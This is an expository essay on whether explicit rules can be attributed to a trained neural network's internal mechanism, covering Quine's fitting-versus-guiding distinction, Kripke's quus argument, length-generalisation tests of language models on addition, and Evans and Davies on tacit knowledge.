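# Attributing Explicit Rules to the Internal Mechanism of a Learning Machine

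## Fitting a rule and being guided by one

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a skill from examples. When a network does its job well, people tend to describe what it does with a rule: it adds two numbers, makes the verb agree with the subject, or labels a picture "cat" when the picture shows a cat. A rule in this sense is a general instruction or function, stated by an observer, that fixes the output for each input and sometimes the intermediate steps. Even a rule that matches all of a network's outputs may not describe how the network produces them. A network could give the right sum for every pair of numbers without doing anything that resembles the addition children learn at school.

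When can an observer say that a machine uses a rule, rather than merely behaving as if it did? Philosophers and linguists argued over the same question around 1970, about human speakers and the rules of English grammar. Today the question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal mechanisms behind a trained network's behaviour. Researchers now have tools that nobody had in 1970, but they have not agreed on what would count as success. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

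### What a trained network is

A network consists of simple units with connections between them. While the network processes an input, each unit takes on a number, its activation. Each connection also has a number, its weight, which measures how strongly one unit affects the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism*, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and usually adjusts the total, for instance by setting it to zero if it falls below a threshold. Suppose two units with activations 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 2 and −1. The third unit gets 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5, which is 1.5, and passes that on. Input units receive the data, hidden units in between do this calculation layer by layer, and output units hold the answer. Since all the units compute in much the same way, a network that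 pronounces written English differs from one that recognises faces mostly in its weights.

Training sets those weights, which start at random values. A training program presents an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. It repeats this, typically for hundreds of thousands of rounds. If training succeeds, the network can handle inputs that were not in the training set. Current systems are vastly larger than those for which researchers first developed this process, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they still learn this way, from data instead of hand-written instructions, and their inner workings "remain poorly understood".

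A network can learn a task without anyone stating a rule for it. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tenses of English verbs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it learned 460 verbs, most of them regular, in about 200 rounds, and did fairly well on new verbs. During training it went through a phase of producing "broked" for "broke", as children do. Nobody had put in the rule "add -ed", and such errors alone don't show that the network had learned the rule and was applying it too widely. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that the network did badly on some new regular verbs, which is odd for a machine that applies a general rule. Reading the weights would not have shown whether it had learned the rule, because the weights are only a long list of numbers.

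In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed that engineers build a simple "child-machine" and educate it, since programming an adult mind directly would take too long. He warned that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the pupil would do. In ordinary computing, the programmer aims at a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. It is therefore possible to predict a machine's behavior without understanding the procedure that produces it, and this is usually the situation with trained networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar point with the slogan "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown", and compares the interpreter with a physicist who studies the weather.

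Turing asked how a machine's rules can change if its rules of operation are supposed to describe how it will react whatever its history. He answered that the rules that change in learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind". Similarly, a network's instructions for multiplying by weights, adding up and adjusting the weights stay the same throughout, and the engineers who wrote them know them exactly. But the engineers don't know whether a rule such as "carry the one" is at work at the level of the task. Every network "just does arithmetic on its weights", so that description doesn't explain how this one adds.

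### One function, several procedures

A machine could add whole numbers from 0 to 99 using a lookup table of 10,000 entries, one for each ordered pair. Given 47 and 38, it finds the entry for that pair and reads off 85. A second machine could use only the sums of single digits and an instruction for carrying. It adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down 5, carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, which also gives 85. A third could start at 47 and count up 38 times. All three machines give the same answer for all 10,000 pairs, but only the second adds digits column by column and carries.

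Two rules or procedures are extensionally equivalent over a range of inputs if they give the same output for every input in that range. Within the table's range, the two machines give the same answer to every sum, so their answers can't be used to tell them apart. They differ on three-digit numbers, because the table has no entries for them and the carrying machine can still add them.

This is a stronger relation than agreement on the cases tried so far. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and equally to the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. These rules are not extensionally equivalent, because a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate them. Mistakes of this sort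 happen in practice. Budding cites a vision model, examined by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that recognised horses by a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in the dataset. The test pictures came from the same dataset, so good test scores had hidden the problem. More varied testing is the remedy in such cases, but it does not help when the rival procedures really are equivalent.

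Making the behaviour richer does not help either. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. A person types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line, then searches again when the person replies. The list is finite, because only finitely many strings of sentences fit into an hour's typing, though no team could ever compile it. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply a capacity for sensible behaviour. A reader may reject his conclusion about intelligence, but the construction itself is harder to reject. It is a vastly larger version of the addition table, and the same method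 works for any task with finitely many possible inputs.

### Quine's schoolboys

The best-known form of the underlying distinction comes from W. V. Quine. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), he asks the reader to imagine two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one that draws on the Latin grammarians and a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposes that they are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they specify the same infinite set of well-formed English sentences, though he admits that the real books fall short of this at some points. Boys at one school in Denmark learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike.

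Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each guides only half of them. Fitting, also called conformity, is "a matter of true description", and both grammars are true of the boys' English. Guiding is "a matter of cause and effect", and only one of the two grammars helped produce a given boy's English. Native speakers of English also fit both grammars, but neither grammar guides them, apart from the little they learned at school. A falling stone likewise fits the law of falling bodies without being guided by it.

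Quine attached a further condition: a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker knows the rule and can state it. A network that produces only sums or labels cannot state a rule, so under this condition no rule could guide it. The causal part of his idea can still apply to such a network, and writers on networks such as Budding keep only that part. On this looser reading, a rule guides a machine when the rule, or a structure in the machine that corresponds to it, is among the causes of what the machine does.

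The looser reading is close to the one that Quine was attacking. The linguist Noam Chomsky credited ordinary speakers with an unconscious system of grammatical rules. As Quine understood this doctrine, the rules guide native speakers rather than merely fitting their behavior, even though the speakers cannot state them. It follows that two extensionally equivalent grammars, which allow exactly the same sentences, need not be equally correct. Suppose one grammar divides "dogs chase cats" into "dogs chase" and "cats", while the other divides it into "dogs" and "chase cats". According to the doctrine, one division is right and the other wrong, because speakers tacitly follow only one of them.

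What evidence could show this? Quine granted a good deal to his opponents. Speakers must have some general habit for building sentences, since nobody could learn infinitely many of them one at a time. His doubts concerned the additional claim that they unconsciously favour one system over an equivalent one. Their verdicts on which sentences are well formed cannot support that claim, because equivalent grammars agree on all such verdicts. So if the claim means anything, Quine argued, it has to connect with other dispositions to behave in observable ways, perhaps a readiness to make certain transformations or inferences and not others. (Asking the speakers themselves which division is the real one struck him as circular.)

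A natural reply is that any grammar that differs much from the familiar one, yet yields exactly the same sentences, would presumably be too contrived for anyone to have in their head. Quine used this reply against his opponents. If there are no manageable rivals, grammarians can keep choosing the simplest grammar that yields the right sentences, without making any claim about anyone's unconscious preferences. The doctrine adds something only where rival grammars are about equally simple, and there simplicity cannot decide between them. Quine found such rivals plausible because mathematicians often find quite different sets of axioms for the same body of theorems. He allowed that an inquiry might convince him that speakers have one system rather than the other, but he first wanted to know what the criteria were.

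King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine's challenge, but argues that the answer fails. Slezak (2007), in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, takes Chomsky's side and complains that critics keep repeating Quine's objection however often Chomsky clarifies his position. Slezak finds the same dispute in the reception of Descartes, who proposed that the mind judges an object's distance from the separation and direction of the two eyes. Descartes thought this process implicitly contains a surveyor's reasoning, and one modern commentator objects to the suggestion that people "actually use geometry" when they see. Slezak thinks such worries come from picturing a little surveyor inside the head. In his view, the geometry is meant only as a computational model of an unconscious process.

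That seems a fair reply to anyone who finds unconscious rules absurd. It is less clear that it answers Quine, who could accept computational models as respectable and still ask how to choose between two that give the same output. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies later tried to answer that question by appealing to the causal structure inside the speaker. Quine had only behaviour to go on, whereas an observer of a network can read and change every weight and activation. But Quine's demand for criteria still applies, because someone has to say which facts about those weights and activations would make it true that the network adds by carrying rather than by looking sums up.

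### Rules that a machine stores

The question of whether a machine is guided by a rule or merely fits it hardly arises for the digital computer that Turing described. This computer has a store, an executive unit that performs single operations, and a control. Part of the store holds a "table of instructions". For example, the instruction 6809430217 means that the machine should add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result in position 4302; the final 17 specifies the operation. The control ensures that the machine carries out the instructions in order. An observer who knows the code can find the rule in the store and read it. A rule is explicitly represented when the machine stores the rule itself as an item and reads that item during processing. Both conditions are necessary. A grammar book saved on a computer, for instance, has no influence on the computer's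 output if no program ever opens it.

Budding puts older expert systems such as Cyc in this class because they draw on a database of rules that people wrote in advance. She argues that neural networks fall outside it because their weights determine how they process an input, and individual weights don't generally correspond to individual rules. But if researchers could locate and describe the structure that encodes a rule in a network, she adds, the network would in a sense have the rule explicitly, even if finding it took special tools. The lack of a readable list of rules is good evidence that engineers didn't write rules into a network, but weaker evidence that training can't produce them.

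Someone who sees a network add correctly and attributes the schoolbook rule of carrying to it might therefore be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the network fits the rule. Its answers agree with those that carrying would give, but they agree equally well with the lookup table. A stronger claim is that the rule guides the network, so that something inside it corresponds to the carried 1 and helps to cause the answer. This claim rules out the lookup table but allows for occasional wrong sums, just as a boy who learned his English from Jespersen will sometimes slip. The strongest claim is that the network stores the rule as an item that amounts to the instruction to carry, and reads that item whenever it adds.

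## Kripke's doubt about which function a machine computes

The weakest of these claims is that a network fits the rule of addition. We can test this by entering sums and checking the answers, but we can try only finitely many pairs of whole numbers, and addition has an answer for every pair. The philosopher Saul Kripke based a sceptical argument on this limit in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. His main example is a person doing sums, but he applied the same reasoning to machines.

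### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but he doubts that addition is what she has always meant by "plus". Perhaps she meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus" or quaddition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives its definition:

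x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

So 20 quus 30 is 50, the same as 20 plus 30, but 68 quus 57 is 5. All the woman's past answers agree with both functions. She can't point out that she always said "plus", because the sceptic is asking what she meant by that word. Feser (2012) notes in *Kripke contra computationalism* that it wouldn't help if she had once thought "I mean plus, not quus", since the sceptic would ask what she meant by those words too. She might say that she adds by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the total. But she has counted only finitely many heaps, so perhaps by "count" she meant something that differs from counting for large heaps.

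The sceptic calls his suggestion wild and no doubt false. But he argues that if it is false, some fact must make it false, and he asks what that fact is.

The example also applies to machines. A tester who enters every pair of numbers from 0 to 56 into an adding machine collects 3,249 answers. If they are all correct, they fit quaddition as well as addition, because the two functions give the same results over that range. Entering 68 and 57 and getting 125 rules out quaddition, but not a function that first departs from addition at a million. However long the testing goes on, there is a largest number tested, and a function could depart from addition beyond it.

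Kripke's sceptic grants the woman a perfect memory of everything she has done and thought, and asks what in that record makes addition the function she meant. His question differs from the ordinary worry that the future need not resemble the past, though the two may look alike. Whatever she cites must also show that 125 is the answer she *ought* to give, not merely the answer she is about to give. For a machine, the corresponding question is which function it computes, in a sense of "computes" that would make its next output right or wrong.

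### What the machine would do

A natural reply appeals to dispositions. A glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile, because it would shatter if someone dropped it. Similarly, a machine that has never added 68 and 57 may be built so that it would print 125. The reply seems even stronger for machines than for people, since an engineer can work out the answer from the wiring without pressing a key. Several commenters on Feser's post made this objection, including a former programmer who thought it obvious that an adding machine could be told from a quadding one by its logic gates.

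Kripke had three objections to the dispositional reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out for the human case. The first is that dispositions are finite too. Nobody is disposed to give the sum of two numbers that would take more than a lifetime to read out, so a person's dispositions fit both addition and "skaddition", which gives the sum for numbers short enough to handle and 5 for all others. The second is that dispositions include mistakes. Someone might regularly answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If she means whatever function her answers fit, she never makes a mistake, so we can't say, as we would like to, that she is adding incorrectly. The third, which Kripke thought most basic, is that a disposition concerns what someone will do, while a rule determines what she should do.

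Two more of Feser's commenters gave examples from real hardware. One owned a Texas Instruments calculator that displayed "Error" when a sum got too large, and asked who is to say whether it fails to add such numbers or correctly computes a function whose value for them is "Error". The other observed that on an ordinary processor, repeatedly adding 1 eventually leads back to the starting number. A register of eight binary digits holds the numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 100 to 200 leaves 44, which is 300 minus 256. This could be faulty addition or correct addition on a clock with 256 hours. An engineer can predict the 44 from the circuit diagram, but the diagram fits both descriptions, and the engineer normally chooses between them by reading the manual.

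The former programmer is therefore right that someone who knows the wiring can predict what the machine will do with 68 and 57, which is more than Quine's linguists could predict about their speakers. But it doesn't follow that the wiring makes one answer correct.

### The argument from malfunction

Kripke set out his argument about machines in a long footnote in the book and in lectures in 1984, which remain largely unpublished. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs it from a transcript of the lecture Kripke gave in Austria. The argument is directed at functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a process, much as a step in a program is the same step on any computer that runs it. Functionalists often compare the mind to a computer, and they assume that a physical computer embodies a definite abstract program. Kripke attacked that assumption.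 Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, remarks that many people regard it as the strongest part of functionalism.

Applied to addition, the argument has five steps:

1. Addition has a correct answer for infinitely many pairs of numbers.
2. Every physical machine has limited storage, sometimes malfunctions and in the end breaks down, so no physical machine gives all of those answers.
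3. "This machine computes addition" can therefore only mean that the machine would give the sum of any two numbers if it did not malfunction or break down.
4. A machine malfunctions when it does something other than what it is supposed to do, and what it is supposed to do depends on which program it is meant to run.
5. So nobody can use the notion of malfunction to find out which function a machine computes without having settled that question already.

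Kripke spent a good part of the lecture on finite automata, abstract machines with a fixed amount of memory, and explained that they can add but can't multiply. An automaton that receives two numbers digit by digit from the right can add them by remembering only whether to carry, however long they are, but multiplication needs more memory as the numbers grow. Limited storage alone would not be enough to start the argument, because a defender of the claim that people multiply might turn to Turing machines, which have unlimited storage. But Kripke said that a Turing machine is really a program, and that anything that runs it is made of gears, circuits or brain tissue, which wear out. Burgess illustrates the consequence with "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below N and zero for all others, where N is a power of ten so large that no input anyone ever meets will reach it.

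Burgess regards the relativity of malfunction as the most important point in the lecture. Unlike "this machine is hot", the statement "this machine is malfunctioning" is incomplete unless it specifies a program. A machine can malfunction *as an implementation of* a program for multiplying, and that may well be a physical fact about it, but the same machine in the same state may be working perfectly as an implementation of some other program. Feser gives the example of a stuck gear. Under a sufficiently odd program, the gear is supposed to stick and would be malfunctioning if it turned freely.

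Buechner describes the result as a circle. To find out which function a machine computes, one has to idealise its behaviour by setting aside the breakdowns, but one must already know the function to tell which events were breakdowns.

People rarely notice this problem with computers, because the makers intended them to run certain programs and anyone in doubt can ask the makers. No human designed the brain, and Kripke noted that functionalists would generally not want to say that a god did. Burgess adds that even if a god had designed it, nobody has been told which programs it was intended to run. A trained network falls between computers and brains. Its makers chose the architecture and the training method and can be asked about both, but they did not write the procedure by which it turns 68 and 57 into 125.

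### Stabler's reply

Three years after the lecture, Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that the standard account of computing a function needs only "a very minor and natural elaboration" to escape the circle. On the standard account, roughly, a physical system computes a function if one can pair its states with inputs and outputs so that the state for an input always leads to the state for the correct output. No real system always does this, so an amendment has to specify, without mentioning the function, the conditions under which the system must behave this way.

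This is possible for simple machines. A mechanical adder, for example, may have one wheel for each decimal column, with each wheel advancing the next by one when it passes 9. The conditions might be that all wheels turn freely, that no tooth is missing, and that longer numbers get extra wheels of the same make on the left. Under these conditions, it follows from the mechanics that the adder shows the sum of any two numbers, however long. The conditions don't refer to sums, so the account isn't circular.

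Kripke could still ask why these are the right conditions. If the seventh wheel is jammed and "the seventh wheel is jammed" is added to the list, the same adder computes another function just as definitely. Anyone who prefers free wheels to jammed ones seems to have addition in mind already. So Stabler's claim looks correct as far as the circularity is concerned, since physical facts can make it true that a machine computes a given function under given conditions. But the amendment doesn't identify a single function that the machine computes however the conditions are chosen. This may be a serious problem for a functionalist who wants it to be a plain fact that a brain adds. An observer of machines can simply state the conditions along with the function, much as a chemist gives the pressure along with the boiling point of water.

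Buechner's later paper, *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), draws a far more drastic conclusion. Buechner thinks the argument threatens the textbook definition of computers as physical machines that perform physical computations, and that people may never know what computers are. He also denies that this is weak scepticism, the kind that attacks one source of evidence and leaves others open. His denial is plausible when the question is which function a machine computes, without qualification, but harder to accept when we ask only which function it computes with its wheels free, because the evidence for that is ordinary mechanics.

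Addition is simpler than quaddition, so perhaps the machine computes the simplest function that roughly matches its outputs. Kripke answered that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would itself need interpreting. Burgess mentions a reply in the spirit of the philosopher David Lewis, on which some functions are more natural than others independently of human judgment, and addition is one of the natural ones. Burgess responds only with an "incredulous stare". For someone studying a network, the proposal has a more practical drawback. If a network adds correctly up to 20 digits and produces nonsense from 21 digits on, addition may still be the simplest function that roughly matches its outputs, and the observer would be crediting the network with answers that it never gives.

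The adder also had an advantage over networks, since it is clear what it means to extend it by adding copies of a part it already has. Kripke mocked the corresponding idea for people, who would need extra brain matter to add enormous numbers. Nobody knows what such people would do; they might go mad, or start to quadd. A network accepts longer numbers without any rebuilding, up to some limit, but nothing guarantees that its weights process the twenty-first digit as they process the twentieth, so whether it still adds has to be tested.

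### What makes a network's answer wrong

When a network answers 75 to 47 + 38, no part of it has broken down, and every multiplication went exactly as the weights prescribe. *Miscomputing Individualistically* distinguishes miscomputing, in which a device still computes but violates a norm for how it should, from ceasing to compute, as when its battery dies. Others had conflated the two. If the 75 is an error, it is a miscomputation, so there must be a norm that it violates. Reading the weights will not reveal that norm, because the weights produced the 75.

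One obvious candidate is the training objective, the measure that training tries to improve, because it shaped the network. But training applied it to finitely many examples. If none of them had more than 20 digits, then addition and a variant that gives 5 for all longer numbers score equally well on every one. Buechner, as Feser reports him, argues similarly that for any program natural selection might have put into the brain, another has equal survival value. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, consider a more careful version, in which the objective works like a disposition and covers new cases of the same type. They reply that the sceptic will ask why anyone should assume that the new cases are of the same type. Language models raise a further problem, because their objective rewards them for predicting text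 and some texts contain wrong sums. By that standard, 75 will sometimes be the right continuation.

The users' purposes are a better candidate, and people settle the matter this way for calculators, but users can have different purposes. The past-tense network of Rumelhart and McClelland produced "broked", which is a mistake if the network is supposed to produce correct English, but is evidence for the network as a model of how children learn to speak. Buechner asks in a note which user gets to stipulate a computer's function and what that user would have to know, but leaves both questions open. Purposes can also change without any change in the machine, so if purposes determine what it computes, its function is not a fact about the machine alone, as Kripke argued.

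Kripke's book starts from a paradox in section 201 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*: whatever someone does agrees with some interpretation of the rule, so the rule seems to settle nothing about what to do. Wittgenstein concluded that grasping a rule can't always be a matter of interpreting it. People show their grasp of a rule in what they call following it and going against it in particular cases, and in that sense following a rule is a practice. Kripke developed this into what he called a sceptical solution. On this view, no fact about the woman makes it true that she means addition, but the people around her may say that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they will correct her when she says 5.

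Fenoglio (2026) says in *Asymmetric Communication* that language models take part in only one side of this practice. People assess what the models produce and answer for the consequences of relying on it. Fenoglio thinks greater capability would not change this, because a position in a practice is not an ability that a test could detect, though he leaves open whether future institutions might give machines one. Barman and colleagues add that a speaker is open to correction for as long as she goes on speaking, whereas a model under test is scored against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". They also point out that a practice determines which answer is correct but does not show what ability produces it.

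To say that a network merely conforms to the rule for addition, it is enough that the observers have a practice of adding. They state the rule, and their practice makes 85 the right answer to 47 + 38. The network's answers can agree or disagree with that practice even if the network means nothing by "plus". If the sceptic asks what the observers themselves mean by "plus", the difficulty is no greater for people who study networks than for anyone else who adds. But observers can't infer agreement on all sums from agreement on the sums they tried. A defensible claim of conformity therefore specifies a range of inputs and a rate of success.

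### The challenge as a test for language models

Barman and colleagues use Kripke's argument to criticize how researchers evaluate language models. They argue that a benchmark is one more finite history of use, and that including unfamiliar cases doesn't change this if those cases are close to the training data. They prefer tests that keep a rule fixed and move steadily further from the examples on which a model learned it.

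Addition suits this well because extra digits make the problem longer without changing the rule. The researchers trained several small and medium-sized models on 50,000 sums each, with numbers up to a set length, and then tested them on 2,000 sums in each of three ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
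|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Apart from the weak GPT-2, these models are close to being quadders, since they mostly agree with addition up to a threshold and then depart from it, though not by answering 5. Someone who tested Lucie-7B only on numbers of up to 30 digits would have had good reason to report that it adds. The column markers in the fourth row show which digits belong in the same column, but not how to carry. They make a large difference, and Barman and colleagues take this to mean that the added structure, more than the examples, determines how the model continues beyond its training.

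Barman and colleagues infer from the sudden collapse that the models never acquired the rule, since a system that had acquired it should decline gradually as memory and precision run short. That inference is open to doubt, because the Texas Instruments calculator also collapses when numbers outgrow its display, yet it adds by a perfectly good procedure below that size. They concede part of this point, acknowledging that longer numbers test whether a model can represent long numerals as well as whether it can add them, and that their experiments do not fully separate the two.

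Another experiment tested whether models can extract a rule and reuse it. It used 214 school word problems, each paired with a variant that has the same structure. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to state the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the variants directly and Qwen3-8B solved 90.2%, but when they had to use their own formulas, they solved 86.9% and 72.0%. When the researchers made the quantities most extreme, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5%. It had found the right formula for 191 of the problems but applied it correctly to these quantities in only 90 of them.

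These are open models, some of them years old, so the scores don't show what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do. The method's limits apply to newer models too. A model that passed every one of these tests would only have produced a longer finite record of answers, so the tests can refute the claim that a model adds but can't establish it for all numbers. Barman and colleagues say that a purely use-based account lacks abstraction and recursion, the repeated application of a rule to its own results. They don't claim to have built a system that has them.

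In the last experiment, the instructions explained column addition, so the models did not have to discover the rule. They were told to add the last digits and the carry, write down a digit, and repeat with what was left. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero. Some decline would be expected even from a system that follows the rule but occasionally slips. If the small risk of a slip is the same in every column, 90% accuracy on five columns implies about 48% on 35, and 82% implies about 25%. Qwen's result is not far below its predicted score, but Llama's is much worse than a constant rate of slips would explain.

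But the models also had to write out every intermediate state, and only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of states. This makes the charitable reading of its score hard to maintain.

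## Explicit rules, tacit rules and the structure of causes

A language model that gives the right sum while writing out the wrong carries may still have something inside it that functions as a carry. Its answers can't show whether it does, for the reason Quine gave about equivalent grammars. In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a way to settle such questions for human speakers, using an invented language with few enough sentences to list in full. Martin Davies later turned the proposal into a general criterion. Both wanted to describe a state between fitting a rule and storing it. In this sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when its causal structure mirrors the structure of the rule, without the rule being stored anywhere as an item.

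### A language of a hundred sentences

Evans's language has ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". A sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while "F" means bald and "G" means happy. So "Fa" means that John is bald, and "Gb" means that Harry is happy.

One theory of this language has 100 axioms, or basic statements, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another theory works word by word. Ten axioms specify what the names stand for, ten specify when the predicates apply, and a rule of combination makes a sentence true if its predicate applies to the thing named. The axiom for "b" gives Harry and the axiom for "G" gives happiness, so "Gb" means that Harry is happy. The two theories agree on every sentence, so asking speakers what the sentences mean will never show which theory they rely on.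 The theories are related in the same way as the addition table and the machine that carries.

Evans suggested that crediting a speaker with the word-by-word theory means crediting her with a disposition for each word. She tacitly knows that "a" stands for John if she is disposed to combine it correctly with any predicate she tacitly knows. If she tacitly knows that "F" applies to whatever is bald, she will judge "Fa" true, on hearing it, if and only if John is bald. The definition for predicates is the same, with the roles exchanged. Evans also required that an underlying state in the speaker cause these judgements, and not just that they follow a regular pattern. The list therefore requires 100 such states, while the word-by-word theory requires 20, each of which helps to explain how she understands ten different sentences.

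Evans did not regard these states as beliefs. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains why with Evans's example of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. A person who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but she may also keep her family away from it, or eat a little more every day to build up resistance. How she acts on the belief depends on what else she believes and wants. The rat's state leads only to avoidance, and a speaker's state for "a" is similarly limited, since it only helps her interpret sentences that contain "a".

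Johnson and Lepore (2004), in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, report a related argument by Stephen Stich. Suppose a speaker's unconscious grammar contains a certain rule, and a wealthy theorist convinces her that she will receive a million dollars if that rule is correct. If she believed the rule as she believes other things, she would conclude that she was about to be rich, but she does not draw that conclusion.

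*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning? (2020)* goes further and concludes that such a state "isn't any form of knowledge", because it has no connection with the speaker's own reasons or concepts. That may well be right about the word "knowledge", but an observer who wants to know whether a rule guides a machine is asking what causes its behaviour, and these states could be among the causes.

### Shared axioms and shared causes

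Davies's criterion requires that wherever a theory uses the same axiom to derive several results, the system has a single component that helps to cause all the corresponding responses. Davies called such a process causally systematic, relative to the pattern in question, and called the component a causal common factor. In the case of Evans's language, the theory uses the axiom for "a" to derive the meanings of "Fa", "Ga" and eight other sentences. A speaker who tacitly knows that axiom must therefore have a single state that helps to cause the responses to all ten.

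The same test applies to addition. Of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, 4,500 have last digits that add up to 10 or more, and column addition uses the instruction to carry for all of them. A machine tacitly knows that instruction only if one component is responsible for the extra ten in every case. The lookup table fails the test because its correct answers for these pairs come from 4,500 unconnected entries.

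Neither the whole table nor the set of its 4,500 entries with a carry is a real common factor behind the answers to sums with a carry. The whole table takes part in every answer, so it is equally involved in sums without a carry. The 4,500 entries could be called a single component, but they don't work together, since correcting or damaging one has no effect on the others. A real common factor acts in all the cases of its kind, so a change to it affects all of them.

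Evans thought a good account of the brain would decide between the theories, but he also described evidence that doesn't require such an account. Suppose a learner has heard and understood "F" with all ten names and "a" with all ten predicates, which makes 19 of the 100 sentences. If she can now understand the other 81, that favours the word-by-word theory, since a list would not help her with sentences she hasn't met. Losses through illness or forgetting provide similar evidence. On the word-by-word theory, a speaker who loses "a" should lose all ten sentences containing it together, whereas entries on a list could disappear one at a time. Johnson and Lepore also mention evidence from the structure that people perceive in the sentences they hear.

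These patterns don't distinguish the word-by-word theory from a similar theory that has no separate rule of combination. In the similar theory, each predicate axiom includes its own rule for combining the predicate with a name. The axiom for "F", for example, is that "F" followed by any name makes a true sentence if the thing named is bald. This theory has 20 axioms instead of 21, and Davies asked in 1987 whether so small a difference could matter. He answered by appealing to how speakers revise their understanding. Suppose a learner has taken all the sentences to be about the present and discovers that they are about the past, so that "Fa" means that John *was* bald. The number of separate corrections she needs depends on how her understanding is organised.

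| | List of sentences | Word axioms with a separate rule of combination | Word axioms with combination built into each predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of axioms | 100 | 21 | 20 |
| After meeting 19 well-chosen sentences | Understands 19 | Understands 100 | Understands 100 |
| If the state for "a" fails | No such state; sentences can go singly | Ten sentences go together | Ten sentences go together |
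| Changing "is" to "was" throughout | 100 corrections | One correction | Ten corrections |

Davies also showed that patterns of loss can mislead. He imagined a speaker whose brain stores the full list of 100 meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which two kinds of nutrient keep alive. If the supply of one nutrient to a row fails, she forgets the meanings of all ten sentences with the same name at once, just as if she had lost an axiom for that name. But she has no such axiom. The ten cells fail together because they share a supply, regardless of what they store. The difference shows when she revises a meaning, because correcting one cell leaves the other nine unchanged.

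*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why revision couldn't have its own equivalent of the nutrients, something that produces the right pattern of corrections without containing what could properly be called information about a name. The question seems fair, because Davies had not given a full account of what information is. It also suggests that when knocking out a group of units in a network removes a whole family of answers, this is weak evidence of a shared rule, because those units may only have played the same role as the nutrients. A more informative test is to change the supposed state for "a" from John to Harry and see whether the ten sentences are now about Harry.

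### Does this answer Quine?

Quine had demanded a link with other observable dispositions, and learning, loss and revision provide it. They are also the right kind of evidence, because they depend on how a speaker's understanding is organised as well as on which sentences she understands.

Johnson and Lepore point out that Quine's challenge is ambiguous. Quine may be asking how there *could* be evidence for one grammar over an equivalent one. An imaginary case is enough to answer this, and they offer a world in which hypnotised people write down their grammars on request. But he may also be asking whether there actually is such evidence about real speakers, which they think is closer to what he had in mind and harder to answer. Evans's language is enough to answer the first question. Answering the second for English requires data about patients and children, but for a network an experimenter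 can produce the data by changing the machine.

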